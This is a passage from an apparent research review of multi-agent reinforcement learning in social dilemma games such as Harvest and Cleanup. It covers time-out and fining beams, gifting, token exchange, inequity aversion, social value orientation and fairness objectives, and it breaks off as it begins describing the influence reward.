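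This difference affects what selfish agents can gain from shooting. An agent that removes a rival can immediately pick the apples the rival would have taken, whereas an agent that fines a rival gains only if the rival learns to pick less, and then everyone nearby shares the benefit. Each fine also lowers the group's total reward by 51, so a group can keep its apples growing and still have a poor collective return. Hughes and colleagues found this with agents averse to earning less than others, which protected the apples but lost much of their reward to fines.

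### Four measures of a group's success

An agent's own return is a poor indicator of how the group is doing, so Perolat and colleagues defined four measures of the social outcome. Let R_i be the return of agent i, N the number of agents and T the number of steps in an episode. Each measure is an average over episodes.

- Efficiency is U = (R_1 + … + R_N) / T, the group's total reward per step.
- Equality is E = 1 − (Σ_i Σ_j |R_i − R_j|) / (2N Σ_i R_i), or 1 minus the Gini coefficient. It is 1 when all agents earn the same and 1/N when one agent earns everything.
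- Sustainability is S = (t_1 + … + t_N) / N, where t_i is the average step at which agent i collects its rewards. A group that harvests evenly over 1,000 steps scores about 500, and one that strips the field evenly over the first 200 steps scores about 100.
- Peace is P = (NT − total steps in time-out) / T, the average number of agents in play. With twelve agents, 120 removals of 25 steps each lower it from 12 to 9.

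High equality is not necessarily a good sign. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), plain independent learners scored well on a measure of welfare in a version of Harvest only because they were all equally poor. Peace can also be high while the agents are destroying the resource together.

### Collapse and recovery

Perolat and colleagues trained independent learners with deep Q-networks of the same small size as those in Gathering. They first trained a single agent alone on a small map, where it learned to harvest sustainably and came close to the best possible route. The learning algorithm can cope with regrowth when nobody else is harvesting, which makes it more likely that a group's failure comes from a conflict of interest. However, learning is also harder in a group, where each agent's restraint has little visible effect.

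On a large open map, the groups went through three phases.

In the first phase, which lasted about 900 episodes, the agents began by wandering at random and eating whatever apples they came across. Efficiency was close to its peak. The agents gradually learned to head for dense clusters of apples, and they soon stopped using the beam because it brought them no benefit.

From about episode 900, the agents had all become so good at picking apples that the apples could not recover, and every agent got fewer. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples per episode as when they acted at random, and the field was bare about halfway through the episode.

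Efficiency and sustainability began to rise again at about episode 1,500. When apples were scarce, agents discovered that removing a rival left more apples for themselves, and they later learned to do the same when apples were more plentiful. With fewer agents picking at any moment, the apples had time to grow back. Efficiency eventually rose slightly above its pre-collapse level, while peace kept falling.

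When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, sustainability was much lower and the agents often exhausted the field before the episode ended. The recovery therefore depended on agents forcing each other out of the game, rather than learning to leave apples for the group's sake. *Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026) describes this as sustainability through exclusion.

### Territory and inequality

In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could use the beam. It learned to hold a territory by driving the others out, and it kept a healthy stock of apples inside. The other eleven stripped most of the remaining area. The agent with the beam moved around a smaller part of the map than they did but earned more. Like the owner of the four-apple block, it could expect to collect the apples it left to regrow. Territories have also developed in real lobster fisheries and among people playing a similar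 game in the laboratory.

Perolat and colleagues then let every agent shoot, and used walls to vary how easy it was to defend a region. When each region had a single entrance, the first agent that learned to keep others out could take most of the rewards for a long time. Its advantage eventually faded if the regions were equally fertile, but if one region had denser apples, the other agents never caught up. With several entrances or no walls, learning first gave no such advantage.

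Even the recovered groups did not use the beam in the way that was best for them, because the shooting that had let them escape one social dilemma was itself another. After 3,000 episodes of training, an agent that shot at others earned more than one that did not, however many of the others shot. In equilibrium every agent would therefore shoot, but the average return was highest when seven of them did not.

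Independent learners do not always deplete a shared resource permanently. In this game, after a long period of depletion, they recovered through constant conflict. Where the map allowed it, they also became very unequal.

Other independent learners have not recovered. Hughes and colleagues' baseline agents, which could only fine each other, failed to reach a good outcome for the group. The independent agents in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* peaked early and then settled at a much lower level, with hardly any apples left at the end of an episode. The type of beam could plausibly explain why Perolat and colleagues' results differ from Hughes and colleagues', since a fine does not reduce the number of pickers. But the two studies also used different learning algorithms, group sizes and regrowth odds, so comparing them cannot show whether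 the beam caused the difference.

### Giving rewards to other agents

*Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lupu and Precup, 2020) lets the agents in Harvest reward each other by adding one action, a gifting beam with the same range as the time-out beam. Each gift is a reward of 1, divided equally among all the agents the beam reaches. The learning algorithm has no rule for when to give, so each agent has to learn for itself whether giving is worthwhile.

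They compared three rules for who pays:

- Under the zero-sum rule, an agent can give as often as it likes, but each gift costs it 1. The group's total reward stays the same.
- Under the fixed-budget rule, each agent starts the episode with 40 to give away. It pays nothing from its own reward and cannot keep what it does not give.
- Under the replenishable rule, the budget starts at zero and grows by 1 for every two apples the agent collects. Gifts received do not add to it.

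Groups of ten agents trained under each rule, and a fourth set of groups trained without gifts. All did about equally well for the first 1,000 episodes. From about episode 1,500 to episode 3,500, the groups without gifts and the groups with either kind of budget went through the collapse that Perolat and colleagues had described. The zero-sum groups had only a small dip and reached their best performance at about episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes before the others.

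The advantage was limited to avoiding the collapse, and all the groups finished with similar levels of peace and equality. By then they had almost stopped giving. Agents with budgets still chose the gifting action occasionally, but mainly as a way to wait after their budget had run out.

### Why the costly gifts worked best

Gifts helped most when they reduced the giver's own reward. Lupu and Precup's main explanation is that this gave agents an early reason to practise with the time-out beam. Agents trained by Q-learning start by choosing actions at random, so at first they often give without having learned to. Under the zero-sum rule, a gift lowers the giver's reward by 1 if another agent is in range and leaves it unchanged if the area is clear. An agent can therefore avoid the loss by first using the beam to remove any agent in front of it. By the time apples became scarce, the zero-sum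 agents could already aim the beam well.

Their record of shots supports this. For most of the time that the other groups were collapsing, the zero-sum agents fired about a quarter as often as agents without gifts, yet they kept more of their rivals out of play. Agents under the budget rules did not get the same training, because a gift from a budget does not change the giver's reward and so gives it no signal about whether anyone was in range.

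Lupu and Precup also found some evidence of restraint. They tested saved copies of the agents from different points in training with both beams switched off. Between episodes 1,500 and 3,000, the zero-sum agents harvested more sustainably than the others and sometimes left isolated apples alone. Lupu and Precup believe the agents had been using gifts to encourage each other to hold back. With more training, these agents became as greedy as the rest.

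The evidence for this second explanation is weaker because it is mostly about timing: the zero-sum agents' rate of giving levelled off at about the time their greed was growing. A useful control would be a beam that reduces the user's reward by 1 when another agent is in range but gives the target nothing. If agents with that beam also avoided the collapse, the gifts would not be needed to explain the result.

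Chelărescu writes that the method exposed a need for "a very large number of opportunities for altruism", which real settings may not offer. Lupu and Precup took this condition from the philosopher Christopher Stephens's work on reciprocal altruism, in which an animal makes a sacrifice to help another and can expect help in return later. They did not measure how many opportunities are needed, but they considered the condition easily satisfied in their experiment. Ten agents playing 2,500 episodes of 1,000 steps make up to 25 million choices, and each one is a chance to give.

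Stephens's other condition is that agents can recognise cheaters, which accept help and never return it. Harvest did not meet this condition, because the agents all looked alike and could not tell who had given what. Lupu and Precup suggest this may be why giving died out. When agents cannot recognise cheaters, each does best to accept gifts and spend its own time collecting apples.

### What gifts can change in a Stag Hunt

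*Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (Wang, Beliaev and colleagues, 2021) studies zero-sum gifts in games simple enough to analyse exactly. In its Stag Hunt, two agents that hunt together get 2 each and an agent that forages gets 1. An agent that hunts alone gets −2 in the low-risk version, −6 in the medium-risk version and −10 in the high-risk version. The low-risk version has the same payoffs as Peysakhovich and Lerer's example, where a selfish agent hunts only if it estimates that its partner is more than 75 percent likely to hunt. The threshold rises to 87.5 percent in the medium-risk version and about 92 percent in the high-risk one.

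In a game with N players, suppose each player i chooses a gift g_i along with its ordinary action. Its payoff then changes by

−g_i + (the sum of the other players' gifts) / (N − 1).

Wang and colleagues proved that these gifts create no new pure equilibria in a one-shot game, meaning equilibria in which no player chooses at random. The proof has two steps:

1. Whatever the others do, a player that gives g_i gets exactly g_i less than it would by taking the same ordinary action and giving nothing. Giving is therefore never a best response, and every gift in a pure equilibrium must be zero.
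2. When all gifts are zero, the payoffs are those of the original game. A set of actions is therefore an equilibrium of the game with gifts exactly when it was an equilibrium without them.

Zero-sum gifts therefore cannot make cooperation stable in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual defection remains the only equilibrium. In a Stag Hunt, joint hunting is already an equilibrium, and gifts may make learners more likely to reach it. The proof does not cover repeated games, in which a player can base its later actions on whether it received a gift.

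Wang and colleagues trained pairs of Q-learning agents from 1,024 random starting points and counted how often they ended up hunting together. A gift was worth 10. In the versions with three and four players, every agent played the medium-risk game with every other agent. In the repeated version, two agents played that game ten times in a row.

| Game | Joint hunting without gifts | Joint hunting with gifts |
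|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| Medium risk | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| High risk | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Medium risk, three players | 7.8% | 12.1% |
| Medium risk, four players | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| Medium risk, repeated | 0.0% | 19.7% |

Gifts helped most when hunting alone carried a large penalty. In the low-risk game, agents with gifts did slightly worse than agents without them. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra actions made exploration harder, though a gap of 3.4 percentage points could also be due to chance. Even where gifts helped, about four runs in five still ended in foraging. A single gift was also worth five times an agent's reward from a successful hunt.

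Wang and colleagues describe a gift as a way to lower the partner's risk, but this can't be the direct cause in their one-shot game. The partner receives the gift whether it hunts or forages, so the gift does not make hunting more attractive relative to foraging, and it cancels out of the partner's learning update.

The giver's loss is a better explanation. In their mathematical analysis, agents learn by gradient ascent, and an agent's preference for an action grows in proportion to the action's probability and to how far its payoff exceeds the agent's average. Gifts that reduce the giver's reward lower that average. Both actions without a gift then compare better with the average, and the preference for the more common one grows the most. An agent that leans toward hunting can therefore learn to hunt consistently before the losses from hunting alone discourage it. The same effect would push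 an agent that leans toward foraging further in that direction, but in a risky Stag Hunt such an agent would usually have ended up foraging anyway. If this is right, gifts worked in the Stag Hunt for a reason similar to the one in Harvest, because in both games the giver's loss mattered more than the recipient's gain.

### Gifting in recent tests

Recent results for gifting as a free choice are mostly poor. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (Kölle, Hager and colleagues, 2026) tested it in repeated versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and Chicken, with Q-learning agents that used small simulated quantum circuits in place of neural networks. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents with zero-sum gifts quickly stopped giving and ended in mutual defection, just like agents without gifts. Agents with a budget of 10 gifts per episode cooperated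 for brief periods but did poorly overall.

This reverses the order that Lupu and Precup found, in which zero-sum gifts did best. If zero-sum gifts helped in Harvest mainly by teaching agents to use the time-out beam, that would explain the difference, because these matrix games have no beam. However, the learners were unusual, and Kölle and colleagues did not test gifting in the part of their study that used Harvest.

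The most successful method in their comparison was an exchange of tokens. An agent that is doing at least as well as it expected sends its partner a token worth 1. If the partner, counting that token, is also doing at least as well as it expected, it replies with a positive token. Otherwise, it replies with a negative one. A defector that gains by harming its partner is therefore likely to receive a negative token. With the best version of this method, the agents cooperated with each other more than 87 percent of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Unlike giving a gift, sending a token does not reduce the sender's reward, and the agents cannot learn to stop sending tokens because the exchange is part of the algorithm.

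A weakness of both tokens and gifts is that someone has to choose their size. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) calculated that a token must be worth at least P − S and at least (T − R)/3 to produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In their example, with payoffs of −1 for mutual cooperation (R), −2 for mutual defection (P), 0 for exploiting a cooperator (T) and −3 for being exploited (S), the minimum is 1. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten leaves the dilemma unchanged but raises the minimum to 10. Altmann and colleagues point out that researchers have also used a value of 1 for other incentives, including gifts, without further analysis.

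Their alternative ties the transfer to the agents' rewards. An agent that is doing at least as well as expected reports its latest reward to its neighbour. The neighbour subtracts this from its own recent average, and the difference is added to the first agent's reward and taken from the neighbour's. If a defector earns 0 while its cooperating neighbour has averaged −3, the difference is −3, so the defector ends up with −3 and the cooperator with 0. This swap of payoffs makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other agent does. Multiplying all the rewards by the same number does not change this. The method depends on honest reports, since a defector that claimed to have earned less would lose less.

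Gifts can also fail when the giver loses no reward by giving. Malenfant and Richards (2025), in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, placed two agents in a grid where each has its own locked door but they share a single key. An agent gets a small reward for opening its own door, and both get a larger one if they open both doors. To earn the larger reward, the first agent to use the key must then drop it for the other, which cannot see that the first agent dropped it.

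An agent loses nothing by dropping the key after using it, so this task is not a social dilemma. Yet every algorithm that Malenfant and Richards first tried earned the shared reward less often than agents acting at random. When they let agents observe their own previous actions, simple policy-gradient agents began to succeed, but the more specialised multi-agent algorithms still failed. The reward for dropping the key comes late, and only if the other agent has learned to use it. An agent that gives from a budget in Harvest faces a similar difficulty, because any benefit from the gift depends on what the recipient later learns.

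Some researchers keep the transfer of rewards but don't let agents decide whether to give. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, each agent gives every other agent a share of its reward based on its estimate of their relationship, so it can give less to an agent that does not cooperate. In the contracts that Willis and colleagues studied, all agents commit to exchanging a fixed share of their rewards. In two of the three Harvest maps in *SocialJax*, an exchange ratio of 0.75 was enough to come within 5 percent of the best return. On the open map, the agents needed a fully common reward, because holding back from harvesting is harder there.

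Reputation is another way to deal with cheaters, and it does not require gifts between agents. In Wu's experiments, each agent forms an opinion of the others from what it sees them do and averages its opinions with those of agents nearby. An agent's reputation then affects its own reward. In Harvest, spreading opinions this way raised the rewards from apples and made the agents more peaceful and their harvesting more sustainable. However, fixed rules determine which behaviour earns a good opinion, so the agents learn to follow a standard the designer chose.

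## Cleanup: a public good and aversion to unequal rewards

Hughes and colleagues built Cleanup, a public goods game, alongside their version of Harvest. An agent in Harvest can cooperate by leaving apples unpicked, but cooperating in Cleanup takes work. Apples grow in an orchard only if an agent clears waste from a river elsewhere on the map. The agent earns nothing for cleaning, and the others can eat the apples in the meantime.

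### The rules

Each apple gives a reward of 1. At each step, waste appears in the river with probability 0.5, until it covers 40 percent of the river. At that point the river is saturated and no apples grow. Below that level, the apple growth rate falls linearly as waste builds up. Each episode starts with the river just past saturation, so no agent can earn anything until one of them cleans. An agent must leave the orchard to clean because the cleaning beam has a short range. Agents can also fine each other on the same terms as in Harvest.

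If each new piece of waste fills one square, the group has to clear a square every two steps on average to keep the amount of waste constant, or about 500 squares in a 1,000-step episode.

According to the paper's supplement, an apple appears with probability 0.125x, where x is the saturation of the river. Taken literally, this makes apples grow fastest when the river is dirtiest, which contradicts the paper's description of the game. The intended formula is probably 0.125(1 − x), with x equal to 1 at saturation. The documentation for a later seven-player version, *Clean Up*, supports this reading, because growth there depends on how clean the river is, with a maximum rate of 0.05 and no growth once waste covers 40 percent. If growth falls linearly between those points, the rate is 0.025 when waste covers 20 percent. Because the maximum rate differs between versions, total returns are not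 directly comparable across papers that use different versions.

To draw the Schelling diagram for Cleanup, Hughes and colleagues took away some agents' ability to clean, which forced them to free-ride. They gave the others a small extra reward for the group's success to encourage cleaning. The resulting payoffs met the conditions for a social dilemma.

This method leaves out real agents' option to clean only when nobody else does. An agent that never cleans earns nothing if the others don't clean either, so it may do better to clean for its own benefit when nobody else will. In this respect Cleanup can resemble Chicken. The guide to timf34's *Sequential Social Dilemma Games*, an open-source version of both games, accordingly describes the diagrams as showing that an agent can "almost always" gain by defecting.

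Results with selfish learners are consistent with this. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, pairs of selfish agents always ended up with one cleaner and one free-rider. In groups of five, a cleaner shares the new apples with more agents, and Hughes and colleagues' selfish agents failed to reach a good outcome for the group.

### Guilt and envy as parts of a reward

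The remedy that Hughes and colleagues tried comes from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. In 1999 they proposed that people dislike unequal outcomes, usually more so when they are the ones who get less. This helps explain how people play the dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a sum of money to give to an anonymous stranger. A purely selfish player would give nothing, but most people give between 10 and 50 percent.

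In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a player i who receives r_i in a group of N has the utility

U_i = r_i − α_i/(N − 1) × Σ_j max(r_j − r_i, 0) − β_i/(N − 1) × Σ_j max(r_i − r_j, 0),

where each sum runs over the other players.

- The first term is the player's own reward.
- The second is a penalty for being behind. It adds up how much more each better-off player earns, divides by the number of other players and multiplies by α_i.
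- The third is a penalty for being ahead. It does the same for players who earn less, with the weight β_i.

Hughes and colleagues compare the second term of the reward function to envy and the third to guilt. These names are convenient, but using them doesn't mean that an agent feels either emotion.

Suppose three players earn 10, 6 and 2, and each has α = 1 and β = 0.5.

| Own reward | Penalty for being behind | Penalty for being ahead | Utility |
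|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.5 × (4 + 8)/2 = 3 | 7 |
| 6 | 1 × 4/2 = 2 | 0.5 × 4/2 = 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 × (8 + 4)/2 = 6 | 0 | −4 |

In the five-player public goods game described earlier, a lone free-rider earns 1.6 while the four contributors earn 0.6 each. Guilt lowers the free-rider's utility by β. If it contributed, everyone would earn 1 and there would be no penalty, so a guilty player contributes when β is above 0.6. Guilt can therefore sustain cooperation in this game, but it can't start it, because everyone earns the same when nobody contributes and guilt then has no effect.

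### Comparing rewards over time

The formula needs a change before it can work in a Markov game, because agents earn their rewards at different moments. If two agents take turns eating apples, each is ahead at one step and behind at the next, even though they are doing equally well. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals that fade with time. Agent j's smoothed reward at step t is

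e_j(t) = γλ × e_j(t − 1) + r_j(t),

where γ is the discount factor and λ is a second number that controls how fast old rewards fade. The smoothed rewards replace r_i and r_j in the two penalties, while the first term remains the agent's actual reward at that step. Every agent can observe everyone's smoothed reward.

Suppose γλ is 0.95 and two agents take turns eating apples, one apple per step. Their smoothed rewards settle at about 10 each, differing by no more than about 0.5.

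Smoothing also increases the total penalty, because the penalty applies at every step until the gap in smoothed rewards fades. The strongest results came from α = 5 and a guilt weight of β = 0.05. With γλ at 0.95, a single apple adds 1 to the smoothed reward at first, then 0.95, then 0.9025, and so on, for a total of 20. If the apple puts the agent ahead of everyone else for that whole time, the guilt penalty totals 20 × 0.05 = 1, which cancels the reward for eating it.

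Hughes and colleagues checked the model in three small games based on the dictator game. Selfish agents never pressed a button that would change how many apples the other player had. Guilty agents often pressed a button that gave the other player apples, even when the apples were their own. Envious agents pressed a button that destroyed a richer player's apples, although they gained none themselves.

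### Each motive works in one game

In the main experiments, groups of five agents played Cleanup and Harvest. The baseline was A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), in which each agent learns a policy and an estimate of its future reward. Hughes and colleagues added either guilt or envy to the same algorithm.

| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Plain A3C | Poor outcome for the group | Poor outcome for the group |
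| Guilt | Large collective return when all five are guilty | Small improvement when all five are guilty |
| Envy | No improvement | Much larger improvement, even with one envious agent in five |

The guilty agents solved Cleanup without relying on fines. They divided the work unequally, with two of the five consistently clearing large amounts of waste.

In Harvest, a single envious agent could keep the apples growing by fining agents that picked too many, but because of the fines, the collective return improved much less than the apple harvest did.

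Envious agents still have a reason to use fines. Suppose an agent with α = 5 is 10 apples behind one of the four others and level with the rest. Its penalty is 5 × 10/4 = 12.5 per step. If it fines the leader, it loses 1 and the leader loses 50. It is then behind only the other three agents, by 1 each, so its penalty falls to 3.75 per step. The penalty stays lower for as long as the original gap would have lasted.

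Hughes and colleagues then delayed the guilt and envy penalties until some time after the inequality arose. The benefit disappeared in both games. This supports their view that the penalties work as an early warning of harm that an agent would otherwise experience only much later.

### Why guilt suits Cleanup and envy suits Harvest

Hughes and colleagues use a model of short-term payoffs to explain the difference between the games. Over a short period, a cooperator earns c and a defector earns d, which is larger, whatever the others do. Suppose x players cooperate in a large group of N.

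Guilt does not affect cooperators, because they are never ahead. A guilty defector is ahead of the cooperators only, who make up a fraction x/N of the group, so its payoff falls to

d − β(d − c)x/N.

Cooperation is then the better choice, even in the short term, when βx/N is above 1. If β is 2, more than half the group must already be cooperating.

Envy has the opposite pattern. Cooperators earn less than defectors, and envy lowers their payoff by a further α_C(d − c)(1 − x/N). Under the model's assumption that envious agents mostly fine defectors, defectors lose more, α_D(d − c)(1 − x/N). Cooperation is better when (α_D − α_C)(1 − x/N) is above 1. If α_D − α_C = 2, this holds when fewer than half the group cooperates.

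Guilt therefore needs many cooperators, while envy is most effective when there are few. In Cleanup, nobody eats until someone cleans, so several agents may learn to clean early in training, and guilt can then keep them cleaning. In Harvest, agents first learn to eat as fast as they can. Few hold back, so guilt has little effect, but an envious agent has many targets.

The two motives also lead agents to learn different things. A guilty agent in Cleanup can reduce its lead quickly by cleaning, because it stops eating and creates apples for others. A fine gives a free-rider a reason to avoid the agent that fined it, but avoiding that agent does not clean the river. In Harvest, the same reaction helps, because an agent that stays away from a guarded patch does not eat the apples there. The model is only a sketch, because it assumes that fines fall mainly on defectors instead of deriving this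 from how agents learn.

A selfish agent can exploit guilty ones. If a guilty agent cleans while a selfish one eats, the guilty agent earns less, so its guilt penalty is zero and its reward gives it no reason to stop cleaning or to fine the free-rider. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, noting that guilt worked only when the whole group had it. Envy gives agents a reason to retaliate, but it did not get the river cleaned in Cleanup.

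### Social value orientation

Cleanup has since become a standard test, including for agents that earn a bonus for influencing others and agents that learn how much reward to give them. Some work has continued to focus on preferences about how rewards are shared. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) studied social value orientation, a term from social psychology for how much weight a person gives to others' outcomes compared with their own.

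They express the division of rewards as an angle:

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward).

The angle is 0° when only the agent gets reward, 45° when its reward equals the others' average, and 90° when only the others get reward. Each agent has a target angle, and its utility is its own reward minus w times the distance between the target and the actual angle. McKee and colleagues call agents with a target of 0° individualistic, those with 45° prosocial, and those with 90° altruistic.

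They trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at random for each episode. In uniform populations all agents had the same target, and in mixed populations the targets varied around a mean. The games were Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. Equality is 1 when all agents earn the same.

| Population | Cleanup: return | Cleanup: equality | HarvestPatch: return | HarvestPatch: equality |
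|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | −9.9 | 0.16 | 587.6 | 0.90 |
| Uniform, 45° | 1.1 | 0.54 | 665.9 | 0.97 |
| Uniform, 90° | 563.8 | 0.41 | 1,552.7 | 0.29 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 6.3 | 0.38 | 764.1 | 0.95 |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 318.5 | 0.64 | 860.9 | 0.91 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,938.5 | 0.87 | 1,167.9 | 0.76 |

Prosocial agents did almost as badly as selfish ones in Cleanup, possibly because the angle in the formula depends only on how the agents divide the reward, not on how much there is. A prosocial agent is as satisfied when everyone earns 1 as when everyone earns 100, so a group that is equally poor has little reason to start cleaning.

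Altruists did produce apples, but they divided them unequally. Every agent wanted the others to have the reward, yet some agents had to take it, so most altruists worked for the group while a few specialised in eating. This is why the altruists in HarvestPatch had both the highest return and the lowest equality.

McKee and colleagues attribute the success of the mixed populations to their diversity. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table, because they trained no uniform population at 75°. The best mixed population in Cleanup therefore differs from the uniform altruists in both average target and variety. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of targets slightly raised the median return in HarvestPatch when the mean target was high, but they found no significant effect of this kind in Cleanup. A target somewhat below 90° may account for much of the improvement in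 Cleanup.

The preferences changed behaviour in the expected direction. McKee and colleagues examined one successful mixed population in each game over 100 episodes. In Cleanup, agents with higher targets cleared more waste and more often left for the river while they could still see apples. In HarvestPatch, they were more likely to spare the last apple in a patch, and they stayed further from other agents, which reduced the pressure on each patch.

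Mixed populations may also make good training partners. In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) found that agents with varied orientations learned varied policies under several kinds of incentives. Agents trained to respond to that variety coped better with unfamiliar partners, but only in some situations.

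### Combining altruism with fairness

Altruism can get the river cleaned, but it does not ensure that agents share the work. Two papers from 2026 try to correct this by adding fairness to the objective. The first, *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, uses the utility

u = (s × R_self^ρ + (1 − s) × R_other^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where R_self and R_other are the two agents' discounted future returns and s is the weight an agent gives to its own. When ρ is 1, this is an ordinary weighted sum. Lower values of ρ make unequal divisions less attractive. With s = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, which the paper uses in Cleanup, an even split of 10 has a utility of 5. If the other agent gets all 10, the utility is about 1.7, and if the agent itself gets everything, it is only about 0.02.

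Using future returns changes how an agent evaluates cleaning. Guilt and envy in Hughes and colleagues' model depend on what agents have already earned, so they leave out the apples that cleaning will produce.

The experiments used pairs of agents in a harder version of Cleanup, where the cleaning beam failed half the time. Each method had ten runs. The baselines were selfish actor-critic agents, agents that shared a reward, and agents with Hughes and colleagues' inequity aversion. An agent counted as a cleaner if it used the beam at least 50 times per episode.

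| Method | Runs in which both agents cleaned | Collective reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 9 of 10 | 0.31 |
| Common reward | 0 of 10 | 0.18 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 of 10 | 0.14 |
| Selfish | 0 of 10 | 0.12 |

The agents with a common reward used the cleaning beam almost as often as the new agents, but one agent in each pair did all the cleaning, and the pair earned much less than the new agents did. When the beam always worked, both of the new agents cleaned in only six of ten runs, and both of the inequity-averse agents cleaned in three.

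Giving the partner's return more weight in the utility led to more cleaning, until the weight became so extreme that one agent did most of the work again. A stronger preference for fairness, the other part of the utility, left total cleaning about the same but divided it more evenly.

In Harvest, the new agents earned 0.72 per step, compared with 0.58 for agents with a common reward, 0.49 for selfish agents and 0.43 for inequity-averse agents. That comparison used a single random seed. All the methods produced fairly equal rewards in Harvest, so there was less inequality to correct. Both games were also tested with only two agents, which makes free-riding easier to overcome than in a group of five. The paper appeared online in 2026 but is dated to a 2022 conference, and its baselines are from about that time.

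Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, use logarithms instead. Each agent maximises

log V_i + a × (sum of log V_j over the other agents),

where V is an agent's expected return and a is the weight on others. A rise from 1 apple to 2 counts as much as a rise from 50 to 100, so it is worth more to help an agent that has little.

In a two-player dilemma with T above R, they show that mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium when a is at least (log T − log R)/(log R − log S). The formula requires positive payoffs, so it can be applied to Leibo and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma by adding 1 to every payoff. This gives T = 5, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 1, and a threshold of about 0.16. Adding 10 instead gives a threshold of about 0.28, although adding a constant to every payoff does not change the original dilemma. In the first version, mutual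 defection also remains an equilibrium until a reaches about 0.76, so between 0.16 and 0.76 the agents face something like a Stag Hunt.

In Cleanup, Xu and colleagues trained seven agents in episodes of 100 steps. With a set to 1, the group ate about 120 apples per episode. Agents that maximised the plain sum of everyone's returns ate about 40, and only two of the seven learned to harvest. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents eat the same amount, was near 0.8 for these agents and much lower with the fair objective. The best value of a was 0.7, because agents that gave everyone equal weight harvested less for themselves, and those with a set to 0.2 were less inclined to clean.

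Xu and colleagues did not include inequity aversion among their baselines. They trained for only 300,000 steps, so the plain-sum agents may not have had time to learn. In the longer experiments described next, agents whose objective included others' total reward but not fairness produced more apples than any fair method, but shared them very unequally.

### Preferences without access to others' rewards

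All the agents described so far in this section that respond to others' rewards can observe those rewards directly. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), each agent receives the others' observations and actions during training, but not their rewards. It learns to predict its own reward from its own observations and actions, then applies this model to the others' observations and actions to estimate what it would have earned in their place.

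The estimates can be used in learning in two ways. One method adds a social term to the agent's reward, as Hughes and colleagues did. It can also include a look-ahead, which adds the future reward the agent would expect in the other agent's position. The second method leaves the reward unchanged and adjusts how strongly each action affects the next policy update.

The look-ahead addresses a flaw in using guilt to solve Cleanup. An agent that has just eaten seems far ahead of one that has just cleaned, even though apples are about to grow for the cleaner. If the penalty for being ahead is strong, agents stop eating. In the paper, agents that saw true rewards harvested nothing under such a penalty, so they needed a weak one.

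The table shows results for five agents in Cleanup, averaged over eight runs. All agents learned with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common policy-gradient algorithm, and could see the whole map. "Benevolent" agents value the others' average outcome without comparing it with their own.

| Agents | See others' rewards | Collective return | Return of poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | No | 248 | 5 |
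| Inequity-averse, as in Hughes and colleagues | Yes | 964 | 96 |
| Benevolent | Yes | 1,530 | 0 |
| Benevolent, estimates in the policy update | No | 1,286 | 83 |
| Inequity-averse, estimates and look-ahead | No | 1,353 | 252 |

The benevolent agents that saw true rewards produced the most, but the two poorest did 96 percent of the cleaning. The inequity-averse agents with estimates and look-ahead each got about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning.

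The improvement over agents with true rewards seems to come from taking future apples into account, so it does not show that estimated rewards are better than true ones. This look-ahead roughly doubled the collective return of the inequity-averse agents that used estimates. Without it, they would have fallen short of the 964 that agents with true rewards achieved.

The look-ahead also depends on a good view of the game. When each agent could see only the 15-by-15 area around itself, cooperation collapsed among inequity-averse agents with look-ahead. They still estimated others' rewards accurately, but they misjudged others' prospects and reacted to inequalities that did not exist. Removing the look-ahead partly restored cooperation. Even with the smaller view, the benevolent agents that used estimates in the policy update kept cooperating.

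In a seven-agent version of Harvest, inequity aversion with true rewards had an average collective return of −1,935, compared with 211 for plain PPO. The inequity-averse agents nearly stopped harvesting or fined each other heavily. Results varied so much between runs that one or two very bad runs may explain the average, but the results still cast doubt on how reliably envy protects a commons. Hughes and colleagues had found that inequity aversion helped with five agents and a different learning algorithm.

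The estimates match others' true rewards only if everyone values the same things. To test a case where they don't, *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* made apples worth 2 instead of 1 to two of the five agents in Cleanup. Agents using estimates still divided the returns more evenly than agents with true rewards, and the collective return was similar. However, under both approaches the two agents ate about as many apples as the others and earned about twice the return.

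## Rewarding agents for influencing others

Agents with inequity aversion or a social value orientation need to know or estimate the others' rewards. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) instead gives an agent a bonus when its actions change what the others do. This bonus does not depend on anyone's welfare, so it is not obvious that it should help in a social dilemma. Jaques and colleagues tested it in Harvest, where agents must leave apples unpicked so that more can grow, and in Cleanup, where someone must clean the river before anyone can eat.

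### The influence reward

An agent k with the influence reward learns to maximise

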